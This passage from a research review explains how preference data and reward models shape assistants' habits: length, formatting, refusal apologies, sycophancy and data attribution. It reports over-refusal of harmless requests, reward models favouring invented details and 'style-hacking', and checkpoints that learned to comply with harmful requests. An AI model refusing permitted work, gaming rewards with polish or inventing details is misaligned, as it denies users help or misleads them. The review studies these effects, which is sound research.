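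AUC measures how well the features predict choices, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.766. A handful of named features thus accounts for about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

Some labellers in Community Alignment wrote down their reasons. A language model matched the reason to at least one of the four active features in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four random inactive ones. The active features seem to capture some of the labellers' reasons, although the matching was probably generous, given the 33% rate for inactive features.

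### Opposite preferences in different datasets

These are some of the larger or more revealing effects:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH | Complies with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
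| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Arena's voters like Markdown formatting, but refusals have a larger effect on their votes. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly declined a toxic request, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other, which often contained unsafe content. HH's labellers, by contrast, preferred answers that refused to help with violent or illegal requests. Many developers mix the two datasets, which trains the model on contradictory preferences about whether to refuse harmful requests.

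People in all the datasets tended to favour direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of that dataset's labellers prefer paragraphs. An assistant trained on these labels could still give nearly everyone lists.

All these effects are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features caused anyone's choice. For example, the pairs suggest that the sustainability result arose because sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the labellers in Community Alignment place themselves in the centre or on the left.

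A model can learn a feature that correlates with labellers' choices even if the feature didn't influence them. For example, a reward model might penalise any mention of sustainability, even in an answer about home insulation. Similarly, HH's labellers may have wanted a useful answer wherever one was possible, while the model may learn never to express doubt. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about people's reasons, but better evidence about what a model could learn from the labels.

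Movva and colleagues tested one such effect by changing the labels. A reward model trained on Arena's votes picked the right answer in only 8.9% of safety questions on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models on which guessing would give 25%. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. After retraining, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Only the labels had changed, so the original labels must have caused the reward model to score unsafe answers higher. The researchers didn't train an assistant with either version.

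### Style and refusals in Arena's rankings

Arena's votes also determine a widely followed ranking of models. In 2024 many users wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the organisation that then ran the site, offered style as an answer. The ordinary ranking gives each model one strength score. Style control adds a term for differences in length and Markdown:

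P(A preferred) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + c × difference in style)

If heavily formatted answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the extra term captures that advantage and keeps it out of the models' strength scores. When LMSYS made this correction, the ranking changed, and LMSYS concluded that style strongly affects a model's position.

Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer to the controls. They caution that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Similarly, an answer may be longer because it contains a useful extra fact, and controlling for length then takes away credit that the model deserved.

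When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ratings with the refusal-related votes reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. So Claude's low rank may have come partly from plain formatting and partly from declining requests that other models fulfilled, and style control adjusts only for the formatting.

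### Compressing preferences into written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) approached the same problem using language models alone. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a list of written principles, the constitution. The inverse method starts with the judgments and works back to the principles. A language model reads each pair of answers with its label and proposes reasons for the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the researchers keep the principles that best reproduce the human choices.

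They tested the principles by giving them to a language model and asking it to label new pairs. In one test, they reversed the human labels, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without the principles, and with 66% when given principles extracted from 65 pairs. The principles didn't improve its agreement with the original labels, because it already shared most of those preferences.

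They also looked for biases in about 13,000 real pairs. Choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched the human choice in 57% of the relevant pairs from Arena and 58% of those from PRISM. For numbered lists, the figures were 62% and 72%. Favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of choices in PRISM but only 41% in Arena, another case where two groups of people had opposite preferences. Although a principle that is right 57% of the time is a poor guide to any single choice, a reward can turn a preference of that size into a habit that appears in most answers, as the pumpkin example showed.

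Findeis and colleagues warn against reading a written principle as a rule that labellers followed. Different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well, and any short list leaves out much of what people considered. Movva and colleagues found that the SAE method identified more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as the written principles did, and that the principles missed the preference for unsafe answers in Arena. But the principles are easy to edit, and a developer can give them directly to a model that judges answers.

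### How reward models learned to favour length

A reward model can amplify a bias in its preference labels, and length is the classic example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared SFT versions of LLaMA 7B with the same models after PPO to isolate the effect of the preference stage. They used human judgments of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack) and synthetic preferences about chat replies (RLCD).

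| Measurement | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains among answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the SFT model, after ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the SFT model, after PPO with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost the whole increase in reward came from writing longer answers. Stack was less extreme, perhaps because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit. For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that knows nothing about content:

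reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

This did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. However, the comparisons were judged by language models, which may themselves favour long answers.

The reward for length also did more than make answers longer. On WebGPT, the answers it produced averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while picking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it could lengthen them only by describing things more fully. If so, rewarding length changed the substance of the answers as well as their style.

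"A Long Way to Go" traced the bias toward longer answers mainly to the reward models. Longer answers were preferred only slightly more often in the preference data, yet the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT. Balancing the data so that longer answers had no advantage removed this correlation, but it also removed most of the reward model's ability to predict people's choices. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Balancing the data also doesn't reliably remove the bias, since a correlation of 0.62 remained on RLCD.

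These were small models from 2023, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a similar gap for other features, including excessive agreement, wordiness and vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with those of people.

Reward models also pick up biases from sources other than preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that a reward model's value biases depend on which pretrained model it was built from. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even leading reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular model families. An assistant may therefore earn extra reward for sounding like the model its reward model was built from.

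### What particular reward models score highly

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured what training on HH adds to a reward model. They compared two small open reward models, one trained on three other datasets and one trained on those plus HH. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text in HH for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature is worth when the prompt and the other features stay the same:

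reward = constant for the prompt + sum of the imprints of all features present + error

A feature's imprint is its estimated effect on the reward, in points. Training on the HH preference data raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Here preference training shifted the reward towards substance, a counterexample to the idea that reward models mostly learn to reward polish.

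Even after this training, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of HH's pairs. Not all of these are clear mistakes. Where both reward models scored the rejected answer higher, GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the human label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both scored the preferred answer higher. Where the models' choices differ from the labels, the labels may be noisy, or the language models may share a bias that people don't have.

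Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the labels dropped from 74% to 71%, and it was somewhat more likely to switch to the rejected answer when the rewording made that answer more positive. The effect is small, but changing the text tests tone more directly than a regression on existing answers does.

Researchers can also use an SAE to find features inside a reward model, then switch them off and see how the score changes. In a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH, a feature for the phrase "I don't know" lowered the score, which fits the bias against uncertainty in HH's labels. Features for parts of web addresses also lowered it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised the score. Switching off the relevant features usually removed only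 part of each effect, so the list of features was incomplete.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search. Their subject was Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. A language model reads answers with their scores and proposes attributes that might explain the high ones. Other models then rewrite answers to add or remove one attribute while changing as little else as possible. An attribute counts as a bias if

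average of (reward with the attribute − reward without it) > 0

and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, prefers the version with the attribute less than half the time. The program keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations on them and tests again.

The strangest finding was that triple spaces between words raised the reward by 0.41 points on average in one round, though the judge preferred them only 3% of the time. The search began with a typo in a sampled answer to a question about politics. The program first proposed spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward, then extra spaces, which raised it, and finally triple spaces.

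A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about events that had never happened. Answers with invented but plausible details scored 2.52 points higher than answers without them, but the judge preferred them in only 16% of cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that such reward models may help explain why the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment became more convincing but not more accurate. That experiment used different reward models, so the connection is still a guess.

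Some preferences also depended on what the user asked for. Skywork-V2-8B rewarded bold type across a broad mix of prompts, but it strongly rewarded lists only when users wanted a how-to guide. Training on such a reward could teach an assistant to use lists for instructions and prose elsewhere. Of the 17 candidate biases from the search, ten held up on new prompts. The researchers examined only one family of reward models, and their rewriting models may have changed more than the intended attribute.

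### Training an adapter to turn features up and down

An audit of a reward model leaves open which of its preferences the assistant will use to raise its score. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tried to observe this directly with a method called FSRL. They froze two of Google's finished assistants, Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, and attached a small network called an adapter to one layer. For each token, the adapter reads the model's internal activity and decides how far to turn each SAE feature up or down:

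new activity = old activity + sum over features of (adjustment × direction of the feature)

The adapter learned from the UltraFeedback preference pairs using SimPO, whose loss falls as the chosen answers become more probable, per token, relative to the rejected ones. Because the rest of the model stayed frozen, this training could change the model's behavior only through the features.

A language model sorted the features by their automatic descriptions. "Style" covered Markdown, lists and punctuation, while "alignment" covered ethics, safety and honesty. The researchers then set the trained adapter's adjustments to zero for one group or both and measured the loss again:

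| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the trained adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features disabled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features disabled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both disabled | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Disabling the style features undid 58% of the improvement in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one. Disabling the alignment features undid 1% and 6%, respectively. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards presentation as a stand-in for quality, and they call this "style-hacking".

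The adapter clearly relied on style features, but the broader conclusion is weakly supported. Google had already trained both models to be helpful and safe, so there may have been little left to learn about ethics or honesty. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with people's, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.76. The two groups also leave out most of what counts as substance, such as facts and reasoning. In the 9B model, more than half of the improvement remained with both groups disabled.

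The adapter also made both models much worse. The 2B model's score in school mathematics fell from 53% to 7%, and the 9B model's from 76% to zero. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Full SimPO training lowered the 2B model's mathematics score by a similar amount, but the 9B model still scored 78%. The factors that drove the adapter may therefore differ from those that drive ordinary preference training, at least in the 9B model.

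Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not alter the style features. The 9B model reached a loss of 2.62, nearly as low as before, and the 2B model reached 3.90. Disabling features after training therefore shows which ones that adapter relied on, but not that style is the only way to fit the preference data. Truthfulness scores rose slightly without the style features, by four points in the smaller model and less than one in the larger, which gives modest support to the idea that style had been displacing something better.

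### From a biased signal to a trained model

Whether an assistant acquires a bias depends partly on how often the model already shows it before RLHF. Triple spacing earned a bonus of 0.41 points, about the same as hedging in the pumpkin example, where a β of 0.05 was enough to make hedging almost universal. But if the SFT model uses triple spacing in one answer in a trillion, the same β will raise that only to about one in 275 million, which is still too rare to notice. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a language model may never learn some of the biases they found. Invented details are a more realistic danger, because language models already produce them without being rewarded for it.

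How much a bias in the labels affects the assistant may also depend on the reward model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) broke down Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores an answer on each relevant criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. When the researchers used preference labels with a gender bias, ordinary reward models largely reproduced it. The criteria-based reward passed much less of the bias on to the trained model, because the criteria left less room to express it.

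They also used rejection sampling to test the effect of changing only the reward. For each set of reward weights, they picked the highest-scoring answer from the same pool of candidates and fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B on the picks. Everything else stayed fixed, so the reward must have caused the differences. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones moved all three models to the right, even on political topics left out of the training. Penalising sycophancy, which the original weights had rewarded, made the models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

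A known bias can predict the direction of a change quite well, as long as the candidate answers include the behaviour. Side effects are harder to avoid. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the reward for fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful but also more harmful, because some requests were harmful.

Inferring that a reward caused a habit is riskier. Even if a reward model gives higher scores to answers with bold type and the assistant trained with it uses a lot of bold type, the habit could have come from the SFT examples, as with InstructGPT's hedging, or from a reward for thorough answers that happened to contain bold type.

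## How apologising becomes a rule when a model refuses

Many chat models of 2023 and 2024 began their refusals with an apology, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The learned rule would be "if refusing, open with an apology". This habit is a good test case for attribution because apologies are easy to count and OpenAI has published experiments that explicitly rewarded apologies in refusals.

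### Counting apologies

To establish the rule, researchers need the rate of apology among refusals and also among all other answers. A model that says sorry in half of its answers, whether it helps or not, is apologetic in general and doesn't follow this particular rule. Comparing checkpoints then shows when the difference between the two rates appeared. The figures below are invented, for a model that answers the same 1,000 prompts at each stage:

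| Checkpoint (invented figures) | Refusals that open with an apology | Other answers that open with an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 of 120 (5%) | 9 of 880 (1%) |
| After SFT | 80 of 400 (20%) | 12 of 600 (2%) |
| After preference training | 374 of 450 (83%) | 11 of 550 (2%) |

In this example, the rule "apologise when refusing" is weak after SFT and strong after preference training, while the rate of apologies in other answers hardly changes. If that rate had also risen to 80%, the model would have learned to apologise whether or not it was refusing.

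The same counts also fit the reverse rule, "if the answer has opened with an apology, refuse". In the last row, 374 of the 385 answers that open with an apology are refusals, compared with 6 of 15 for the base model. A model writes the apology before the refusal, and "sorry" is one of the tokens after which even a base model tends to go on refusing. Researchers could separate the two rules by preventing the model from starting with an apology and checking whether it still refuses. Some of the refusal features found in chat models respond to the request itself, which suggests that the decision to refuse often comes before the apology.

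Refusals also have to be identified by their substance. A list of opening phrases that includes "I am sorry", like the one Du and colleagues used, would make the argument circular, because it would count responses as refusals partly because they apologise. Suppose a model refuses 100 requests and apologises in 60 of them. If the list catches all 60 apologies but only 10 of the 40 blunter refusals, the measured rate of apology will be 60 out of 70, or 86%, instead of 60%.

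### Where the apology could come from

Base models may already have some of this habit. *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) on 100 harmful requests. They refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The chat versions had gone through different kinds of later training, so the gap can't be attributed specifically to SFT or preference training. The test counted opening phrases, including apologies, but didn't report apologies separately.

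A base model has no policy against harmful requests, but refusal is a likely continuation when the prompt features an assistant, and its likelihood depends heavily on how the prompt describes that assistant. In a further test reported in the comments, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt introduced an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Many of these refusals were what the post calls incompetent, in which the model claimed that it didn't understand or wasn't able to comply. One commenter guesses that such sentences, with "Sorry" in front, are extremely common on the internet.

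Newer base models may also have been trained on refusals written by ChatGPT. Refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models often resembled a chat model's. LLaMA 1, whose training text dates from before ChatGPT, tended to refuse in short, blunt statements, while its chat version Vicuna, which had only SFT, gave long, moralising explanations. This fits the idea that ChatGPT's phrasing ended up in later training text, although LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, which might explain its bluntness. If the idea is right, OpenAI's reward training of ChatGPT could have shaped how another company's base model apologises, before that model had any reward training of its own.

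SFT can teach the apology more directly if the example refusals open with one. Human preference labels could then strengthen the habit, but labellers' known preferences for or against refusals don't show what they think of the apology. Labellers can also introduce habits that nobody asked for. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes labellers who favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

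### A reward with the apology written into it

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wanted more control over how a model refuses than labels had given them. They wrote a policy with three types of response. For a request such as how to build a bomb, the model should give a "hard refusal", which contains only a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. For someone in danger of self-harm, it should give a "soft refusal", with a more sympathetic apology and gentle encouragement to seek help. For a harmless request, it should comply.

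They then broke the policy into 21 simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses inability to comply" and "contains judgmental language". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward adds these up:

total reward = score from the ordinary reward model + sum over statements of (weight × probability that the statement is true)

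The ordinary reward model learned only from judgments of helpfulness, on conversations without unsafe requests. When a request called for a hard refusal, the reward model scored perfect refusals, bad refusals and harmful answers about the same.

To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each prompt. For a bomb request these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one with the harmful content. The weights were adjusted to minimise

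average of max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

over all pairs. A pair stops contributing once the better answer leads by a full point. An apology was required for an ideal hard refusal, so an otherwise perfect refusal without one fell short. On harmless requests, apologising was neither required nor forbidden.

The perfect answers also served as SFT examples, and the researchers trained versions with and without them. This makes it possible to separate the effect of imitation from that of the reward. The table gives the share of hard refusals in the ideal style, for a medium-sized model:

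| Training data and reward | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Example refusals, no rule-based reward | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Rule-based reward, no example refusals | 0.0% | 61.7% |
| Example refusals and rule-based reward | 56.2% | 76.7% |
| Human example refusals and preference labels | 53.9% | 93.8% |
| Outdated safety data | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Outdated safety data and rule-based reward | 6.7% | 75.2% |

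In the second row, PPO with a reward for helpfulness alone eliminated the style, which SFT had taught fairly well. Comparing the shares before and after PPO therefore understates the rule-based reward's effect. PPO with that reward raised the share by only about 20 points over SFT, but without the reward the share would have fallen to zero.

A refusal counts towards these percentages only if it has every required element and no undesired ones, so they are not rates of apology. Mu and colleagues print an answer from a larger model trained only on helpfulness data. Asked how to create a bomb, the model begins "I apologize", explains at some length why it won't help and offers assistance with something else. They class this as a bad, judgmental refusal. A model can therefore score zero on ideal style and still apologise. The 0.0% in the second row may mean that PPO made the refusals longer but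 kept many of the apologies.

The scores also come from the same grader and statements used for the reward, though with new prompts and a simpler way of combining them. On a hand-labelled set, the largest grader identified apologies correctly 91% of the time, and the next largest only 67%.

Training on human safety labels produced the ideal style most often, but it also led to more wrong refusals. In a human evaluation of the large models, the version trained this way refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the version with the rule-based reward. It apologised and declined when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. An earlier run refused every harmless request in the test. The researchers traced this to their comparison data, in which only a third of the harmless prompts included a refusal marked as bad. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward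 model's training set and contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model scored unnecessary refusals almost as high as helpful answers.

### What a small bonus can do

The formula for the optimum applies to apologies just as it did to hedging. Suppose that 20% of a model's refusals open with an apology after SFT, that the apology earns a bonus of 0.3 points, and that β is 0.1:

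odds before = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

factor = exp(0.3 / 0.1) = exp(3) ≈ 20

odds after ≈ 0.25 × 20 = 5

share after ≈ 5 / 6 ≈ 83%

The calculation behind the invented table assumes that refusals with and without an apology otherwise earn the same reward, and that the model initially apologises in 20% of its refusals on every prompt. The second assumption can change the result considerably. If the model almost always apologises on a fifth of the prompts but in only one in a thousand refusals on the rest, the average is also about 20%. The bonus then raises the apology rate on the remaining prompts from 0.1% to about 2%, and the overall share only to about 22%.

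A bonus that only apologetic refusals can earn also makes refusing more common. Suppose the SFT model refuses a borderline request 10% of the time and apologises in a fifth of those refusals. If the bonus multiplies the weight of apologetic refusals by 20, the weights before normalising are 0.90 for compliance, 0.08 for plain refusal and 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 for apologetic refusal. The refusal rate rises to 0.48 / 1.38, or about 35%, even though plain refusals earn no bonus. Mu and colleagues guard against this by applying different rules to requests that the model should answer, so that refusing them lowers the reward.

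In practice, training may stop well short of the optimum, because PPO runs for a limited number of steps and a refusal bonus applies only when the model refuses. If prompts that lead to refusals are rare, the model has few chances to learn from the bonus. Mu and colleagues found that training on more safety-related prompts improved refusal style more than it improved any other measure.

An imperfect grader also weakens the bonus. If it assigns a 90% probability of an apology to refusals that contain one and 20% to those that don't, a bonus of 0.3 raises the average reward for apologising by only 0.21. The share of refusals with an apology at the optimum is then about 67%.

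Other parts of the reward can reverse the effect. If apologetic refusals lose 0.5 points because the reward model prefers refusals that go straight to an alternative, the net difference is −0.2 and their share falls from 20% to about 3%. Something like this may have happened with the ideal style as a whole. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, with scores running from 1 for an ideal refusal to −1 for harmful content, only 2.9% of hard refusals were ideal after PPO, compared with 56.2% after SFT alone. The reward was apparently too small to outweigh the ordinary reward model.

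### Four tests for tracing a habit to a reward

Good evidence that a particular reward caused a habit would come from four tests. Mu and colleagues did most of this work for the ideal style of hard refusal:

| Test | Result for the ideal style |
|---|---|
| Does the reward score matched answers higher when they show the habit? | Partly tested: the combined reward nearly always ranked ideal refusals first, but the answers differed in several ways |
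| Does the habit rise when developers apply the reward? | Yes, from 0% to 61.7% without any example refusals |
| Does a larger reward produce more of it? | Yes, from 2.9% to 67.5% when the hand-set weights were ten times larger |
| Does the habit disappear after retraining without the reward? | Yes, 0% instead of 76.7%, with the same SFT data |

Each of the four tests addresses a weakness in another. A reward model can favour a feature that the assistant never learns, as may be the case with triple spaces, so high scores for matched answers aren't enough. A habit that becomes more common during training may be a by-product of a reward for something else, such as politeness or length. Increasing the reward helps to rule out coincidence, though here the researchers multiplied all the weights by ten at once, including the penalty for harmful content. Retraining without the reward is the strongest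 test because everything else can stay fixed, but it can't show which part of a complex reward was responsible.

Mu and colleagues did not run any of these tests on the apology alone. It always appeared together with the statement of inability, the brevity and the absence of judgment. Their experiments give strong evidence that the reward produced a compact style of refusal that included an apology, but much weaker evidence that it produced the apologising itself.

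The missing experiment is fairly simple and would test whether rewarding apologies makes the model apologise more. Researchers could first compare the scores of otherwise identical refusals with and without the words "I'm sorry". They could then train copies of one SFT checkpoint with the reward's weight on the apology set to zero, its normal value and double that, keeping the other reward weights fixed, and count apologies in refusals and in other answers. If the zero-weight copy apologised just as often, the habit would have come from pretraining, the SFT examples or the ordinary reward model. The model with no rule-based reward apologised when it refused the bomb request, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

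### From apologetic refusals to partial help

Mu and colleagues call their policy a simplified example that doesn't reflect any real policy, so we can't use it to establish which rewards shaped ChatGPT's apologies. Developers have also moved towards broader principles in their published guidance.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave, says Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines. Claude should make clear that it isn't helping, but it needn't give its reasons. It should avoid lecturing, preachy wording, needless disclaimers and assuming bad intentions, and should consider alternatives to outright refusal. The advice on declining doesn't prescribe an apology.

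Askell and Carlsmith also give a reason to be wary of fixed phrases. In their view, training even a narrow behaviour often affects a model's broader understanding of what it is. For example, if Claude were taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this doesn't serve the person, it might generalise that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. A compulsory apology could conceivably have a similar effect, but they present the idea as their current understanding, not as an experimental result.

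OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The October 2026 version, which the company introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most of the earlier style rules. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that description in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* because the deleted parts include a section on loving humanity, which Mowshowitz doesn't consider a matter of style.

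The rewards have changed too. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can, whereas earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse. The model first learns by SFT to reason about the safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to how harmful they are, and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as pointing to a safer alternative. GPT-5 gave fewer hard refusals than the earlier model o3, and more often redirected users or gave partial answers that left out the dangerous details. The two models differ in many other ways, but the paper's controlled experiments also favoured the new method. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives, through both SFT and RLHF.

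*SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers against published guidelines, found that OpenAI's models were better than others at avoiding judgmental refusals. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Model Spec, which cover tone and personality as well as safety, GPT-4o scored 72% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Neither result includes a separate rate for apologies, and both describe finished models, so they can't distinguish the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

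Users of newer models could see fewer apologies because the models refuse less often, even if the rule has not changed. If an older model refuses 80 of 100 difficult requests and apologises in 83% of its refusals, users see about 66 apologies. If a newer model refuses only 30 and apologises at the same rate, they see about 25.

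## Tracing a learned behaviour to training examples

Mu and colleagues had 21 written statements in which to look for the cause of a refusal style. Developers who train on preference pairs have only the labels, and an unwanted habit could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of pairs. Data attribution means identifying the training examples responsible for a behaviour. The most direct method would be to leave out each example in turn, retrain the model and see what changes, but a dataset of 378,000 pairs would require 378,000 training runs. Researchers instead estimate how much each example contributed, remove or alter those with the highest estimates, and retrain once. In DPO the labelled pairs are the reward signal, so retraining on edited pairs is one way to test whether a habit disappears when developers remove the reward for it.

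### Matching a behaviour to preference pairs

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe one such method in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. They compared the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from just before and just after DPO to isolate the effect of that stage. Both checkpoints refused certain harmful requests, but the post-DPO checkpoint complied when the prompt had a particular extra feature, while the earlier one still refused. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it was a realistic test for data attribution.

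The method first expresses the change in behaviour as a direction in the model's internal activity. Both checkpoints answer the same prompt. The SFT checkpoint then reads the two answers, and the researchers average its activity over the tokens of each:

behaviour direction = average over prompts of (activity on the DPO model's answer − activity on the SFT model's answer)

They used 150 prompts, selected from 8,000 because only the DPO checkpoint had complied, and only when the extra feature was present. Next, the SFT checkpoint reads the training data, and each preference pair gets a direction of its own:

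pair direction = activity on the chosen answer − activity on the rejected answer

A pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. If the behaviour is complying instead of refusing, a pair scores high when its chosen answer complies and its rejected answer refuses. Swapping the labels flips the sign of the score. A pair whose answers both comply and differ only in length should score close to zero.

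Adding the behaviour direction to the SFT model's activations made it comply with harmful requests that had the extra feature, but hardly changed its responses to those without it. The direction therefore captured this particular behaviour, not just a general loss of caution.

In one of the five highest-scoring pairs, a user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The chosen answer was the poem, and the rejected answer was a refusal. In one of the five lowest-scoring pairs, a user asked for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, and the chosen answer was the refusal. GPT-4o's grades determined these labels. Evidently, compliance was preferred in some pairs and refusal in others, with little relation to how harmful the request was.

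The researchers then edited the data and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

Only the preference data changed, so the edits must have caused the reductions. This is strong evidence of what the 30,000 pairs did as a group, but it can't establish what any one pair did. Goodfire interprets the result of swapping as a sign that many labels were wrong. But swapping also adds thousands of examples of the opposite behaviour, and that alone might explain why it worked better than removal. Swapping slightly lowered the model's school mathematics score, and both edits made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

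The 84% is harder to compare with the other figures. The answers came from twenty models, and if each contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, whereas the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs make up only 8%. The choice of which four to drop also depended on how the pairs were scored. Still, the result suggests that it can matter which model wrote the answers, as well as what a particular pair contains.

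Two other methods ranked the same pairs. In one, GPT-5-mini rated how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The other compared gradients, which describe how each pair would change the model's parameters. Both did better than Goodfire's activity-based method when the fewest pairs were removed, but worse when 30,000 were removed. Once the behaviour direction was available, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with Goodfire's method, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

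### The link to influence functions

The gradient method belongs to an older approach based on influence functions. An influence function estimates how a behaviour B would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

influence of z on B = −(gradient of B) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training loss on z)

A gradient lists how a quantity changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The influence is large if training on z moves the parameters in a direction that changes B substantially. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the finished model, and so how much moving each parameter would worsen the fit to the rest of the data.

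B is usually the model's loss on one particular answer, which can favour training examples that share only the answer's subject or vocabulary. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that had learned to give malicious advice. Its answer to a question about revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy laws, and ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When B was instead the strength of an internal direction for malice, the method pointed to examples about crime and conspiracy theories.

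Concept Influence also helps to explain why simple comparisons of internal activity can work at all. Kowal and colleagues show that two simplifications, treating H as the identity matrix and ignoring how parameters translate into activity, reduce the formula to roughly

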